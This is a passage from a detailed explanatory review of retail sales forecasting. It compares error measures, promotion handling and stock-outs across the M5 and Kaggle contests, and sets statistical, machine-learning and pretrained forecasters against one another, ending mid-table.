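Newer test data may be easier or harder to forecast than older data. In the rainfall study, the loss of one Chronos model was about 8% lower on data from after June 2024, which it could not have been trained on, than on older data from the same group of gauges. The later weather was easier to forecast. Anyone who attributed the difference to leakage would have concluded that leakage hurts accuracy. It is safer to compare methods, including simple benchmarks, on the same new data. *A Later Test Set Is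 Not a New Domain* (2026) argues that even then, a model still benefits from having been pretrained on similar data. A retailer would get the same benefit in practice if its own sales resemble the training data.

A retailer can avoid direct leakage by testing on its own unpublished sales, and indirect leakage by using only sales from after the models' release. But collecting thirteen 28-day test periods takes a year, and by then developers will have released newer models.

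## Promotions, prices and events in the competitions

The M5 organisers gave entrants prices and a calendar but no record of promotions, and they did not measure how much the prices improved forecasts. The organisers of some earlier retail contests supplied promotion data, but their error measures treated promotional spikes in very different ways.

### What the M5 supplied

The price file gave each product's average weekly price in each store, with no entry for weeks when the store did not sell it. The calendar listed special events, such as the Super Bowl and Orthodox Easter, and classified them as sporting, cultural, national or religious. It also marked the days when stores in each state accepted SNAP benefits. SNAP is a federal programme that gives low-income families a debit card for buying food. Many states pay a tenth of recipients on each of ten days a month.

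Makridakis and colleagues write that SNAP days "serve as promotions", but the SNAP variable doesn't record Walmart's own offers. The data didn't list advertised products or special displays, so entrants had to infer promotions from prices. If a product costs $5 for months, $4 for one week and then $5 again, it was probably on promotion. Prices don't show whether a full-price product was on special display. Weekly averages also obscure short offers. Two days at $4 in a week otherwise at $5 would appear as a price of $4.71.

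### The test of events and SNAP days

The organisers tested whether outside information improved their benchmarks. ESX adds two variables to ES_td, the top-down version of exponential smoothing: the number of states with a SNAP day (0 to 3) and whether the date has a special event. Its WRMSSE was 5.7% lower than that of ES_td overall. The gain was 25.5% for the company total, 17.3% for categories and 2.7% for departments within stores. At levels 10, 11 and 12, where the series are single products, the gains were 0.2%, −0.1% and −0.2%. ARIMAX, which adds the same two variables to an ARIMA model, was 13% more accurate than the plain version overall but was also slightly worse at level 12.

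These results do not show whether promotions help to forecast single products. Neither variable is a price, and the organisers fitted both only to total sales. Suppose a company sells 600 units of food and 400 units of other goods a day, and a SNAP day raises food sales by 10%. Total sales rise by 6%, from 1,000 to 1,060. A top-down method that includes this effect raises the forecast for every product by 6%, so it forecasts 636 units of food instead of 660 and 424 units of other goods instead of 400. The total is right, but the forecast for other goods is worse than it would have been without the SNAP variable.

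Even estimating the SNAP effect correctly for each product would barely improve accuracy at the bottom level. If the example product that sells 0.9 units a day sold 10% more on SNAP days, ignoring this would add 0.008 to a mean squared error of about 2.3. A price cut can have a far larger effect. If it lifts sales from 3 units to 11, ignoring it adds 64 to that day's squared error.

The event variable was also crude, because it gave the Super Bowl and Orthodox Easter the same effect. The 25.5% gain comes from a single series over 28 days, so another month could have produced a very different figure.

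### What entrants found about prices

All five winning teams used outside information. Miyahara, who came fourth, and other leading entrants told the organisers that several price-based features were important for accuracy. The organisers take this as evidence that explanatory variables are valuable, but their report does not compare any winning model with the same model trained without prices.

A price feature can be useful to a model even without promotions, because it helps a model trained on thousands of products to tell them apart. A $20 product, for example, usually sells more slowly than a $1 one. A tree model may therefore use the price often even if no price ever changes. To measure how much information about price cuts improves the forecasts, an entrant would have to replace each week's price with the product's usual price, retrain the model and compare the scores.

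Ma and Fildes fitted a separate regression to each product. At the bottom level, these regressions did worse than both ES_bu and boosted trees, even though they used prices, events, weekdays and months. A product whose price has changed twice in five years provides little data for estimating the effect of price. The boosted trees could learn about price changes from all products at once, though they also differed from the regressions in other ways.

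### One promoted week under five measures

Suppose a product sells 10 units a day, but 40 a day during a week-long promotion. The test period is 28 days and includes the whole promotion. Method A ignores the promotion and always forecasts 10. Method B forecasts 30 a day during the promotion and 18 on other days, perhaps because it has not cleanly separated the promotion from ordinary demand.

Method A misses by 30 units on seven days and is exact on the other 21, so its MAE is 210 / 28 = 7.5. Method B misses by 10 units on seven days and by 8 on the other 21, so its MAE is 238 / 28 = 8.5. Squared errors reverse the order. Method A has a mean squared error of 7 × 900 / 28 = 225 and an RMSE of 15, while method B has a mean squared error of 73 and an RMSE of 8.5.

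The table adds the measures of three earlier retail contests on Kaggle. The root mean squared percentage error (RMSPE) divides each error by that day's sales before squaring it. The root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) is the RMSE of the logarithms of sales and forecasts, after adding 1 to each because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The last column shows the best forecast for someone who knows how often promotions occur but not when, and so has to submit one number for all 28 days.

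| Measure | Contest | Method A | Method B | Better | Best single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | | 7.5 | 8.5 | A | 10 |
| RMSE | | 15 | 8.5 | B | 17.5 |
| MAE, promoted week counted five times | Walmart, 2014 | 18.75 | 9.25 | B | 40 |
| RMSPE | Rossmann, 2015 | 38% | 70% | A | 10.6 |
| RMSLE | Favorita, 2018 | 0.66 | 0.49 | B | 14.3 |

Method B would also have the lower RMSSE, the measure used in the M5, because RMSSE divides both RMSEs by the same number. The MAE result depends on how many promoted days fall in the test period. With eight promoted days instead of seven, the two methods would tie, and with nine, method B would win.

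### Walmart, 2014

Casper Bojer and Jens Peder Meldgaard review the three contests in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*:

| Contest | What to forecast | Longest horizon | Promotion data | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Weekly dollar sales of each department in 45 stores | 39 weeks | Markdowns | Average of statistical models |
| Rossmann | Daily dollar sales of 1,115 stores | 48 days | Promotion days of each store | Average of boosted-tree models |
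| Favorita | Daily unit sales of about 210,000 product-store pairs | 16 days | Promotion indicators | Boosted trees and neural networks, averaged |

The Walmart contest was about markdowns, or temporary price cuts, which Walmart runs before major holidays. Zhang, in a study of the same data, names the Super Bowl, Labor Day, Thanksgiving and Christmas as the most significant of these holidays. Errors in those four weeks counted five times as much as errors in other weeks. The training data ended on 1 November 2012, and the next 39 weeks contained three of the four holidays, so those three weeks carried 15 of the 51 units of weight, or 29%.

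The markdown data were poor, however. According to Quantargo's *walmart sales weekly*, they consisted of five anonymised fields, started only in November 2011 and did not cover all stores all the time. Entrants therefore had markdown data for at most one occurrence of each big holiday. A copy of the contest description, *Kaggle-Walmart Sales Forecasting*, says it is hard to predict which departments a markdown will affect.

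The first, second and fourth-placed entrants used none of the extra variables except the holidays. The top eight entrants shifted past data to line up holiday weeks from year to year, so a seasonal method could predict this year's Thanksgiving from last year's. The third-placed entrant took a weighted average of the two closest weeks of the previous year, adjusted it for growth and warm days, and scored only 4% worse than the winner.

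*Learnings from Kaggle Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer, 2019) describes how the winner beat 689 others. For each department, he arranged weekly sales in a table with one column per store and used a standard matrix method to replace the 45 columns with 10 to 15 shared patterns. This removed much of the chance variation in single stores and left clearer seasonal and holiday peaks, which he forecast with exponential smoothing. He averaged these forecasts with those of other models, but they would have won on their own. His method estimated the size of a holiday peak from many stores at once, as global models do, but without machine learning.

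### Rossmann, 2015

For the German drugstore chain Rossmann, entrants knew on which days each store ran a promotion. *ML Project Approach* also lists a longer-running promotion that only some stores joined, with its start date and the months in which it restarted. Syrovatskiy points out in *Rossman store sales* that the contest ignored days when a store was closed. This removed most of the zeros that would have made percentage errors impossible to calculate.

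The winner averaged several models built with XGBoost, another program for boosted trees. His inputs included average sales by weekday and by promotion status, and counters for the days until, into and after a promotion or holiday. With these counters a model can learn, for example, that sales are higher on the first day of an offer than on the fifth. He beat a simple benchmark by 31%, although that benchmark also accounted for promotions by forecasting the median sales for the same store, weekday, year and promotion status. Most of the leading entrants used similar event counters. A hybrid of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost came 26th, 11% behind the winner, and might have done worse without them.

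A percentage measure gives each unit of error little weight on promoted days. In the example, method A's miss of 30 units on a promoted day counts as a 75% error, while method B's miss of 8 units on an ordinary day counts as an 80% error. The measure therefore scores B's miss as worse, although A's would probably matter more to a store that ran out of stock during the promotion.

The measure also penalizes forecasts that are too high much more than those that are too low. One entrant explains in *kaggle forecasting* that if a model forecasts 1,000 on a day when an overlooked holiday cuts sales to 10, the error is 9,900%. A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%. This entrant also found that multiplying every forecast by 0.985 improved the score on both leaderboards. Theory predicts a correction of this size. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form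 a bell curve, and typically vary by 10% around the median, the forecast with the lowest expected squared percentage error is 0.985 times the median.

### Favorita, 2018

The Favorita contest was the most similar to the M5, with daily sales of individual products in individual stores. Nixtla, which makes forecasting software, describes the contest's error measure as a weighted RMSLE in which perishable products count 1.25 times as much as others.

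Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so RMSLE measures how far the forecast is from sales as a ratio. Forecasting 100 units when sales are 200 adds about as much to the error as forecasting 10 when they are 20. Large promotional spikes therefore cannot dominate the score as they do under squared error, but they still count for more than under a percentage error.

The best forecast under this measure is lower than average sales. To find it, a forecaster adds 1 to each possible outcome, averages the logarithms, takes the exponential of the result and subtracts 1. For the product that sells 0, 1, 2 or 5 units with an average of 0.9, this gives 0.53. That is closer to the average than the zero that minimizes MAE, but it still makes the total across stores too low. If all 54 Favorita stores sold this product, the best store forecasts would sum to 29 units a day, while the chain would sell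 49 on average.

The same problem arises when a retailer knows the date of a promotion but not its effect. Suppose an offer will sell either 20 or 60 units a day, with equal probability. The best forecast is 40 under squared error, 35 under Favorita's measure and 24 under Rossmann's. A buyer who ordered 24 units a day would run out half of the time, with less than half of the stock needed.

The winner averaged forecasts from LightGBM models and neural networks, and trained some of the models separately for each of the 16 days ahead. He used only the latest one, three or five of the 55 months of data available. The features were mostly recent averages of sales by store, product and product class, like those that had worked in the Rossmann competition.

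One entrant who rebuilt much of the winning model reported the importance of its inputs in the thread *Corporación Favorita Grocery Sales Forecasting*, on a forum of the course provider fast.ai. In a random forest, the sum and the mean of sales over the previous 14 days accounted for 77% of the total importance, and the best promotion feature for 0.9%. These scores cover all products and days together, and most of the variation in sales is between fast and slow sellers, so an input that matters only on promoted days can have a low score and still be essential on those days.

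### Why outside information helped in some contests

Bojer and Meldgaard conclude that promotions, holidays and other information known in advance were highly useful in most of the six Kaggle contests they reviewed. Weather and economic data helped little, even though entrants received the actual values and did not have to forecast them. The evidence comes mainly from what leading entrants wrote about their methods, not from tests with and without each variable.

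One possible explanation for why the extra variables failed in the Walmart contest is that sales were summed over whole departments. In the M5, however, events and SNAP days helped most at the highest level of aggregation. Both findings make sense if a variable helps at the level where it affects sales. A SNAP day raises food sales across a state, so the effect remains when the organisers add up products. The effect of a markdown on a few products is hard to detect in a department's weekly sales. Rossmann's promotions applied to a store, and entrants had to forecast the store's total sales.

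By this reasoning, price cuts should matter most at level 12 of the M5, where the organisers' test had no price variable. But Walmart keeps its prices low and steady, so the M5 contains few deep cuts for a model to learn from. Data from a chain that relies on discounts, such as Favorita, would be better for measuring how much price cuts matter.

### Scoring promoted and ordinary days separately

A separate score for promoted days would show differences between methods that a single average hides. In the example, method A has an MAE of 0 on ordinary days and 30 on promoted days, while method B's are 8 and 10. A retailer with these scores could use A on ordinary days and B during promotions, for an overall MAE of 2.5, a third of the MAE of the better method alone.

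None of the contests above ranked entries this way. The M5 report breaks scores down by level and horizon, but not by price cuts. The weights in the Walmart contest came closest, but they applied to holiday weeks whether or not a department had markdowns, and entrants still received a single score. Outsiders cannot calculate separate scores for the Kaggle contests because the platform did not release the test data. They can do so for the M5, though they would have to infer promotions from weekly prices.

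Newer retail data make it easier to score promoted days separately, but researchers do not always do so. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2025) forecasts daily sales of hygiene products a year ahead for a large retailer in south-eastern Europe. Its data record promotions, loyalty offers and the prices of competitors within a kilometre. It compares five models on 15 measures, none of which covers promoted days alone.

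Some of these measures compare forecast revenue and profit with the actual amounts, which changes how much promotional sales count. Suppose the example product costs the shop $3 and sells for $5, or $4 during the promotion. Over the 28 days, it brings in $2,170 of revenue and $700 of profit. Method A's forecasts imply $1,330 and $490, and method B's imply $2,730 and $966. Method B is closer on revenue (26% off, against 39%), but method A is closer on profit (30% off, against 38%), because units sold at a discount earn half the usual margin.

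### When the shelf is empty

All of these scores compare forecasts with sales, which fall short of demand when a shop runs out of stock. This is more likely to matter during promotions, when shelves empty fastest. Suppose customers in the example want 40 units a day during the promotion, but the store has only 25. Recorded sales are then 25.

| Method | Ordinary days | Promoted days | RMSE if sales are 40 | RMSE if sales are 25 |
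|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| B | 18 | 30 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Correct forecast of demand | 10 | 40 | 0 | 7.5 |

With the shortage, a forecaster who predicts demand perfectly scores no better than one who ignores the promotion, and slightly worse than method B. A model trained on this promotion would also estimate that the offer multiplies sales by 2.5 instead of 4, and a store that ordered based on that estimate would run out again.

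The M5 data include no stock levels, so they don't show when a listed product had run out. Favorita's training data left out the days without sales, and a contributor to a forum thread for *Corporación Favorita Grocery Sales Forecasting* advised others to put them back. With those days restored, about half of the rows had zero sales, and entrants could only guess from recent sales whether a store had the product in stock. According to another post in the thread, only Favorita knew the true stock during the test period.

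Filling gaps in the training data with estimates can make forecasts less accurate. Hobor and colleagues had records of stock and deliveries, but half of the values in their training data were missing, partly because products came and went. When they used a neural network to fill in the missing values, the RMSSE of LightGBM, trained separately on each product group, rose from 0.758 to 1.205, and that of XGBoost rose from 0.759 to 0.831. They calculated the scores only on days with real data. One possible reason for the increase is that the estimates created a demand history for products that were not on the shelf.

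An organiser with records of stock-outs could at least exclude the affected periods from the score. Innovatiana's *FreshRetailNet-50k* describes a dataset that would allow this, with hourly sales of 50,000 series of perishable goods in 898 stores, along with stock-outs, promotions and weather. The dataset covers only 90 days, so it lacks most yearly holidays. Excluding stock-outs also tends to remove the hours with the highest demand. If a week-long promotion empties the shelf on its three busiest days, only the four quieter days are scored, and a forecast that is too low for the whole promotion can look accurate.

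## Statistical, machine learning and pretrained forecasters compared

In 2018 the organisers of the M competitions reported that statistical methods forecast business data better than machine learning did. Two years later, all five winning entries in their M5 competition used machine learning. The data, the training, the number of entrants and the error measure all differed between the two tests, so the reversal alone does not show that machine learning overtook statistical methods.

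### The 2018 re-test on M3 data

Neural networks had already done worse than simple methods in the M3 competition, published in 2000. An automated neural network had an average sMAPE of 14.1%, compared with 13.0% for Theta, a statistical method that amounts to simple exponential smoothing with a steady trend. In a later contest on part of the same data, none of the 22 neural networks and related methods beat Theta.

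Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, ran a larger test on 1,045 monthly series from the M3, each 81 to 126 months long. They compared eight statistical methods with ten machine learning methods, trained the machine learning methods on one series at a time, and scored forecasts of the last 18 months. At one month ahead, Naive2 (the last value, adjusted for the season) beat half the machine learning methods. Only the two best networks, a plain neural network and a variant that estimates its weights by Bayesian methods, went on to the full 18-month test.

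| Method | Family | sMAPE, 18 months | MASE, 18 months | MASE, months 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | Statistical | 10.89% | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Average of three exponential smoothing methods | Statistical | 10.97% | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | Statistical | 11.26% | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | Statistical | 11.26% | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| ARIMA | Statistical | 11.28% | 0.89 | 1.17 |
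| Bayesian neural network | Machine learning | 12.09% | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| Plain neural network | Machine learning | 12.29% | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| Naive2 | Statistical | 12.77% | 1.05 | 1.35 |

According to the paper's abstract, statistical methods dominated on both measures and at all horizons. That holds for the best method of each family, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Under sMAPE, the Bayesian network was 11% worse than the best statistical method and worse than every other statistical method except Naive2. Under MASE, it was only 4% worse than the best statistical method and beat simple exponential smoothing. In the last six months it also narrowly beat automatic exponential smoothing.

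Makridakis and colleagues prepared the neural networks' data (by removing the seasonal pattern, for instance) in whichever way scored best on the test months, which should have favoured the networks. The networks' problem was probably too little data. The largest plain network had five inputs and eleven hidden nodes, which makes 78 weights to estimate from one series of at most 126 months. It fitted past data better than ARIMA (a scaled error of 2.11 against 2.59) but forecast one month ahead less accurately (an sMAPE of 8.39% against 7.19%). Makridakis and colleagues warned that longer series might reverse their result.

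### The M4: a hybrid wins, pure machine learning loses

The M4, also held in 2018, raised the number of series to 100,000 but kept them short and mostly unrelated. Its main benchmark was the average of three exponential smoothing methods from the table above, and only 17 entries beat it. The University of Nicosia's *The M-Competitions and their far-reaching contributions to the theory and practice* counts 12 of these as combinations of mostly statistical methods. None of the six pure machine learning entries beat the benchmark, and only one beat Naive2.

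Smyl's hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won the M4 by a clear margin. According to *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020), its OWA, the measure used to rank the entries, was 8.6% lower than the benchmark's. The runner-up's was 6.7% lower and the tenth-placed entry's 3.2% lower. Under sMAPE alone, the fourth-placed entry would have been second.

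The two best entries learned from many series at once. According to the software company SAS, they needed 6 and 32 days to forecast all the series on standard hardware, while the naive method took 12 seconds.

Pure machine learning did poorly in the M4 overall, but its performance varied by type of series. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020), a paper on an open-source forecasting toolkit, reproduced key M4 results and added simple machine learning methods. It reports that these beat the statistical methods on the hourly series and came close to the M4 winner. Each hourly series has at least 700 observations, while some yearly series have only 13. But only 414 of the M4's 100,000 series were hourly, so they hardly affected the overall average.

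### What changed between the M4 and the M5

| | M3 re-test | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 1,045, mostly unrelated | 100,000, mostly unrelated | 42,840, all from one retailer |
| Length | 81 to 126 months | From 13 years to 700 hours or more | Up to 1,941 days |
| Other data | None | None | Prices, events, SNAP days |
| Training of machine learning methods | One series at a time | Some global, including the top two entries | Mostly global among the leaders |
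| Competitors | 18 methods, run by the authors | 49 | 5,507 teams |
| Measure | sMAPE and MASE | OWA | WRMSSE |

Each of these changes could have helped machine learning, and the M5 results alone cannot separate their effects. Longer series give a flexible model more examples. Series from the same shops share weekly patterns and holidays, so a global model can learn them once and apply them across the series. Prices and events are also easier to include in boosted trees than in exponential smoothing.

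Global training alone was not enough to beat statistical methods. As benchmarks, the M5 organisers trained a neural network and a random forest on each series separately and on all series together. Global training helped the network only slightly and harmed the random forest, and both remained far less accurate than ES_bu, the bottom-up version of exponential smoothing. Someone who looked only at these benchmarks would have concluded that statistical methods won the M5 too.

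Several hundred of the thousands of teams in the M5 beat ES_bu. The best result tends to improve as more teams compete. If teams' skill followed a bell curve, the best of six would on average be 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 5,507 about 3.7. The M4 had only six pure machine learning entries. The M5 had a very large field, mostly competing on a platform for data scientists, and the organisers compared the winners with one off-the-shelf statistical method, so statistical methods did not get as many attempts.

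The new measure also widened the gap, because almost all of the M5 winner's lead came from summed series, which the M4 did not have. On single products in single stores, the winner's lead was 3%, smaller than the hybrid's 8.6% lead in the M4, though the two competitions used different measures and benchmarks.

### Daily sales at a Greek retailer

Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of statistical and machine learning methods for daily SKU demand forecasting*, removed several of these differences by running both families on the same data. The data covered the 2017 sales of 3,300 products (an SKU is a single stocked item) from a large retailer in the Athens region, without prices or promotions. From mid-September they forecast four successive periods of 24 working days and averaged the RMSSE. They also measured bias as the absolute value of the average error in each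 period, scaled by the average daily change in sales.

| Method | Family | RMSSE | Scaled bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Machine learning | 1.026 | 0.648 |
| Random forest | Machine learning | 1.033 | 0.660 |
| SBA | Statistical | 1.069 | 0.757 |
| Croston's method | Statistical | 1.080 | 0.773 |
| Plain neural network | Machine learning | 1.095 | 0.817 |
| Bayesian neural network | Machine learning | 1.123 | 0.877 |
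| Simple exponential smoothing | Statistical | 1.127 | 0.881 |
| Naive | Statistical | 1.236 | 1.141 |

The boosted trees had a 4% lower RMSSE than SBA, the best statistical method, and a 14% lower bias. Each model was trained on a single product, so the trees' advantage came from neither pooling data across products nor extra variables. The neural networks did worse than Croston's method, as they had against simple methods on the M3 data. The best and worst machine learning methods differed by about 9%, more than twice the difference between the best machine learning method and the best statistical one.

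The trees' advantage came mainly from products that sell on most days, which made up 78% of the sample. On the 240 intermittent and 470 lumpy series, SBA did not differ significantly from the best machine learning methods, perhaps partly because these samples were smaller. The test's uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of series, so the margin for the 240 intermittent series is more than twice as wide as for the 1,326 erratic ones. The test could therefore miss a real advantage of a few per cent.

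Spiliotis and colleagues also trained each machine learning method on all products together. With each product's ADI and CV² as extra inputs, pooling lowered the plain neural network's error from 1.095 to 1.067 and the Bayesian one's from 1.123 to 1.066. It raised the boosted trees' error from 1.026 to at least 1.046. Spiliotis and colleagues conclude that pooling suits networks but not trees, which is surprising given how well global boosted trees did in the M5.

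The experiment's design may explain this result. To save computing time, the pooled models were trained on only three randomly chosen stretches of each product's history, or 9,900 examples in total. A model for a single product could use every stretch of that product's history, and most products had more than 180 days of it. The pooled trees also had no prices or product hierarchy, and so lacked much of the information that M5 entrants used to tell products apart.

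### The VN1 contest: the leaders mixed both families

The VN1 contest of 2024, with its score of absolute error plus bias, drew more than 250 participants or teams. They received weekly sales and prices from July 2020 to 1 January 2024 for about 15,000 combinations of product and location, and forecast the 13 weeks from 8 January. In the final phase each could submit only once and saw no scores until the deadline. Vandeput's article in Foresight lists the best entries, with methods as the entrants described them:

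| Place | Entrant | Methods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Philip Stubbs and Jakub Figura | LightGBM, seasonal ARIMA and a seasonal index | 46.4% |
| 2 | Justin Furlotte | Recursive and direct LightGBM, seasonal Theta | 46.6% |
| 3 | Arsa Nikzad | Recursive LightGBM and MFLES, a boosted decomposition into trend and season | 47.6% |
| 4 | Antoine Schwartz | Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network | 47.7% |
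| 5 | An Hoang | LightGBM and the pretrained forecaster TimesFM | 48.1% |
| 12 | Evandro Cardozo da Silva | Naive | 50.7% |
| Benchmark | | 12-week moving average | 80.5% |

Fourteen of the 20 best entries used LightGBM, which Vandeput recommends as the basis of a company's forecasting. But the top two entries averaged it with classical statistical methods, and ARIMA supplied 30% of the winning forecast. The results therefore don't clearly favor either family. They support averaging different kinds of models, as the M4 results did.

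The naive method placed 12th largely because of when the test started. Suppose a product normally sells 10 units a week, but 20 in each of the six weeks before Christmas. On 1 January, its 12-week average is 15, while the last week's sales are back to 10. The moving average then forecasts 5 units too many every week, so its absolute error and bias are each 50% of sales, which add up to a score of 100%. The naive forecast of 10 is exact. Vandeput expects the naive method would have lost this advantage if the test had started a few weeks later.

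The winners beat the moving average benchmark by 42% but the naive benchmark by 8%. Only about eleven of the more than 250 entrants did at least as well as the naive method. Vandeput notes that most competitors tried several models, but only one competitor concluded that the simplest one was hard to beat that January.

Interviews with the top 20 showed that the leaders could reliably test models on past data and try new ideas quickly. Some tuned their models' settings for up to 200 hours, while others kept the defaults and lost little accuracy. Inputs seemed to matter more than tuning. Nobody in the group reported using business knowledge or checking forecasts by hand.

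The data did not include promotions or stock levels, so the contest could not show which methods handle them best. Vandeput also acknowledges that luck can always affect the results of a single test phase. The 0.2-point difference between first and second place is far too small to rank their methods.

### Boosted trees against neural networks

Hobor and colleagues compared two boosted-tree programs with three neural networks on year-ahead forecasts for hygiene products, and their results show that the two kinds of machine learning can differ widely in accuracy. They trained a separate model for each product group in one run and a single model for the whole category in another. The table gives the RMSSE of each, with gaps in the data left unfilled.

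| Model | Kind | One model per product group | One model for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 0.758 | 0.773 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.759 | 0.784 |
| N-HiTS | Neural network | 0.930 | 1.463 |
| N-BEATS | Neural network | 0.951 | 1.482 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Neural network | 0.952 | 1.319 |

The networks' errors were 23% to 26% larger than LightGBM's when each group had its own model. Training on all groups together raised the trees' errors by 2% to 3% and the networks' errors by 39% to 57%. At the Greek retailer, pooling had helped the networks and harmed the trees. These conflicting results don't show which family generally benefits from global training, although the comparisons differ. The Greek test compared training on one product with training on all products, while this one compared training on a group of products with training on a whole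 category.

Part of the gap between trees and networks may also come from the data, if their validation scores cover different sets of products. Hobor and colleagues gave the trees every series with sales in both the training and validation periods, but gave the networks only series with at least 730 days of training data. Before they filled gaps in the series, only 6,966 of about 70,000 had more than 730 data points.

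All five models are machine learning methods, so the study does not show whether exponential smoothing would have done worse. Temporal Fusion Transformer ranked last in one of these columns but took fourth place in the VN1 contest, ahead of more than ten entries that used LightGBM.

### Pretrained forecasters and the days when something sells

A pretrained forecaster needs no training on the retailer's own data, which makes it easy to try on thousands of slow-selling products. In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested whether such models can predict which days a product will have any sales. They gave 12 models, including TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2, up to a year of past data. They ranked the next 64 days by each model's forecast, from highest to lowest, and checked whether the days with sales came first.

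Each ranking's score is its average precision. For each day with a sale, this measure calculates the share of days with sales among that day and those ranked above it, then averages these shares. If a model ranks four days and sales occur on the days it ranked first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. Random orderings of four days with two sales average 0.68. The skill score is 0 for random ordering and 1 for a perfect ranking, so this model's skill is (0.83 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.48.

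The baseline was a simple summary of the same history, such as how often the product had sold on each weekday. Methods like Croston's would score exactly zero because they forecast the same amount for every day.

| Dataset | Periods without activity | Skill of the reference | Middle model's gain | Best model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon purchases by customer | 87.5% | 0.008 | −0.002 | 0.002 |
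| Favorita | 45.7% | 0.103 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| M5 | 64.1% | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.013 |
| New York taxi pickups, hourly | 73.7% | 0.185 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Wikipedia page views | 65.6% | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

No model gained more than 0.031 on any dataset. On the M5 data, the middle model did slightly worse than the weekday summary. Under another measure of ranking quality, which compares every day with activity to every day without, the middle model was worse than the reference on all five datasets. The reference had a skill of only 0.043 on M5 products, barely better than a random order, so the timing of single sales is close to unpredictable from past sales alone.

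Median forecasts close to zero explain only part of the result. Seven of the 12 models output the median of their forecast distribution, which is zero whenever a sale is less likely than not, so they forecast zero for a day with a 1% chance of a sale and for one with a 49% chance. Outside the Amazon data, these seven models forecast practically zero for all 64 periods in 11% to 54% of cases. The other five models did so in at most 2% of cases but gained just as little.

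Other ways of using the same models did better. When Schoess and von Wangenheim averaged the models' forecast quantiles instead of taking the median, the largest gain over the reference rose from 0.031 to 0.057. They also trained a small linear model to predict sales days from the internal numbers of each of six models, which they left unchanged. This beat the original model's own point forecast in 29 of 30 cases. On the M5 data, the best of these combinations also beat LightGBM trained on the raw history, by 0.007 to 0.012. Leakage is a less likely explanation because the developers of the models in all the winning combinations say they kept the M5 out of their training data. On Favorita's data, all six combinations lost to LightGBM.

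The test covers only a narrow part of retail forecasting. It ignores the quantity sold, leaves out prices and events, and excludes any 64-day window in which a product never sells or sells every day. A retailer that needs forecasts of average demand could still benefit from a model that ranks days poorly.

### TimesFM-3 against classical methods

Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, on 7,200 artificial series, so that none could have been in its training data. They generated the series from nine known processes, each with four lengths of history from 24 to 200 periods, and forecast 12 steps ahead. TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and classical methods did in the other 20.

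TimesFM-3's strength was avoiding large failures. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in a combination, while automatic ARIMA's was up to 2.22 times and the other classical methods did worse still. ARIMA's largest failure occurred with only two years of monthly data, when the software fitted no seasonal pattern. With four or more years of seasonal ARIMA data, ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3 also lost its worst-case advantage at 25 to 48 steps ahead.

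On the series with a sale in 30% of periods, changing the error measure reverses the ranking. The ranges in the table cover the four lengths of history.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in every period | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| Mean of past sales | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |
| SBA | 0.921–1.025 | 0.694–0.763 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its nine quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
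| Chronos-2 | 0.681–0.750 | 0.776–0.808 |

TimesFM-3's usual forecast, the median, is clearly better than SBA on MASE and clearly worse on RMSSE. The mean of the model's nine quantiles is about as good as SBA on both measures, and so is the simple mean of past sales. The artificial sales are independent from one period to the next, so past sales contain nothing else to learn. A pretrained model might improve more on simple methods with real demand.

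Results on real series were mixed. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4, TimesFM-3 had an OWA of 0.862, slightly better than an average of three classical methods (0.868) and clearly better than automatic ARIMA (0.891). Four of the best M4 entries from 2018, with OWAs of 0.831 to 0.849, beat every pretrained model in the test. Some of the pretrained models may have trained on M4 data, so Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026 to rule out memorised answers. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, against 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

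Pretrained models helped most when there was little history. On M4 series cut to their last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.046, against 1.096 for the best classical method. With 48 months, the two were level. Retailers often have little history for new products, but the M4 contains no intermittent series, so the result may not hold for intermittent demand.

AME-TS has the strongest result of any pretrained model on M5 data, beating the M5 winner after further training. Its developers worked years after the test data became public, while the winner forecast sales that nobody outside Walmart had seen. The model's lead on individual items is much larger than any gap between the contest's leading entries, and a new test period would show whether that lead holds.

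### How large the gap between the families is

The next table compares the best statistical method in each test, or the main statistical benchmark, with the best machine learning, hybrid or pretrained forecast. A positive gap means the statistical method had the larger error. The row for the M4 monthly sample covers only the methods Ebrahim and colleagues ran themselves, so it leaves out the 2018 entries, four of which did better than every pretrained model.

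| Test | Measure | Statistical method | Best other method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 re-test | sMAPE | Theta, 10.89% | Bayesian network, 12.09% | −11% |
| M3 re-test | MASE | ARIMA, 0.89 | Bayesian network, 0.93 | −4% |
| M4 | OWA | Average of three smoothing methods (the benchmark) | Hybrid | 8.6% |
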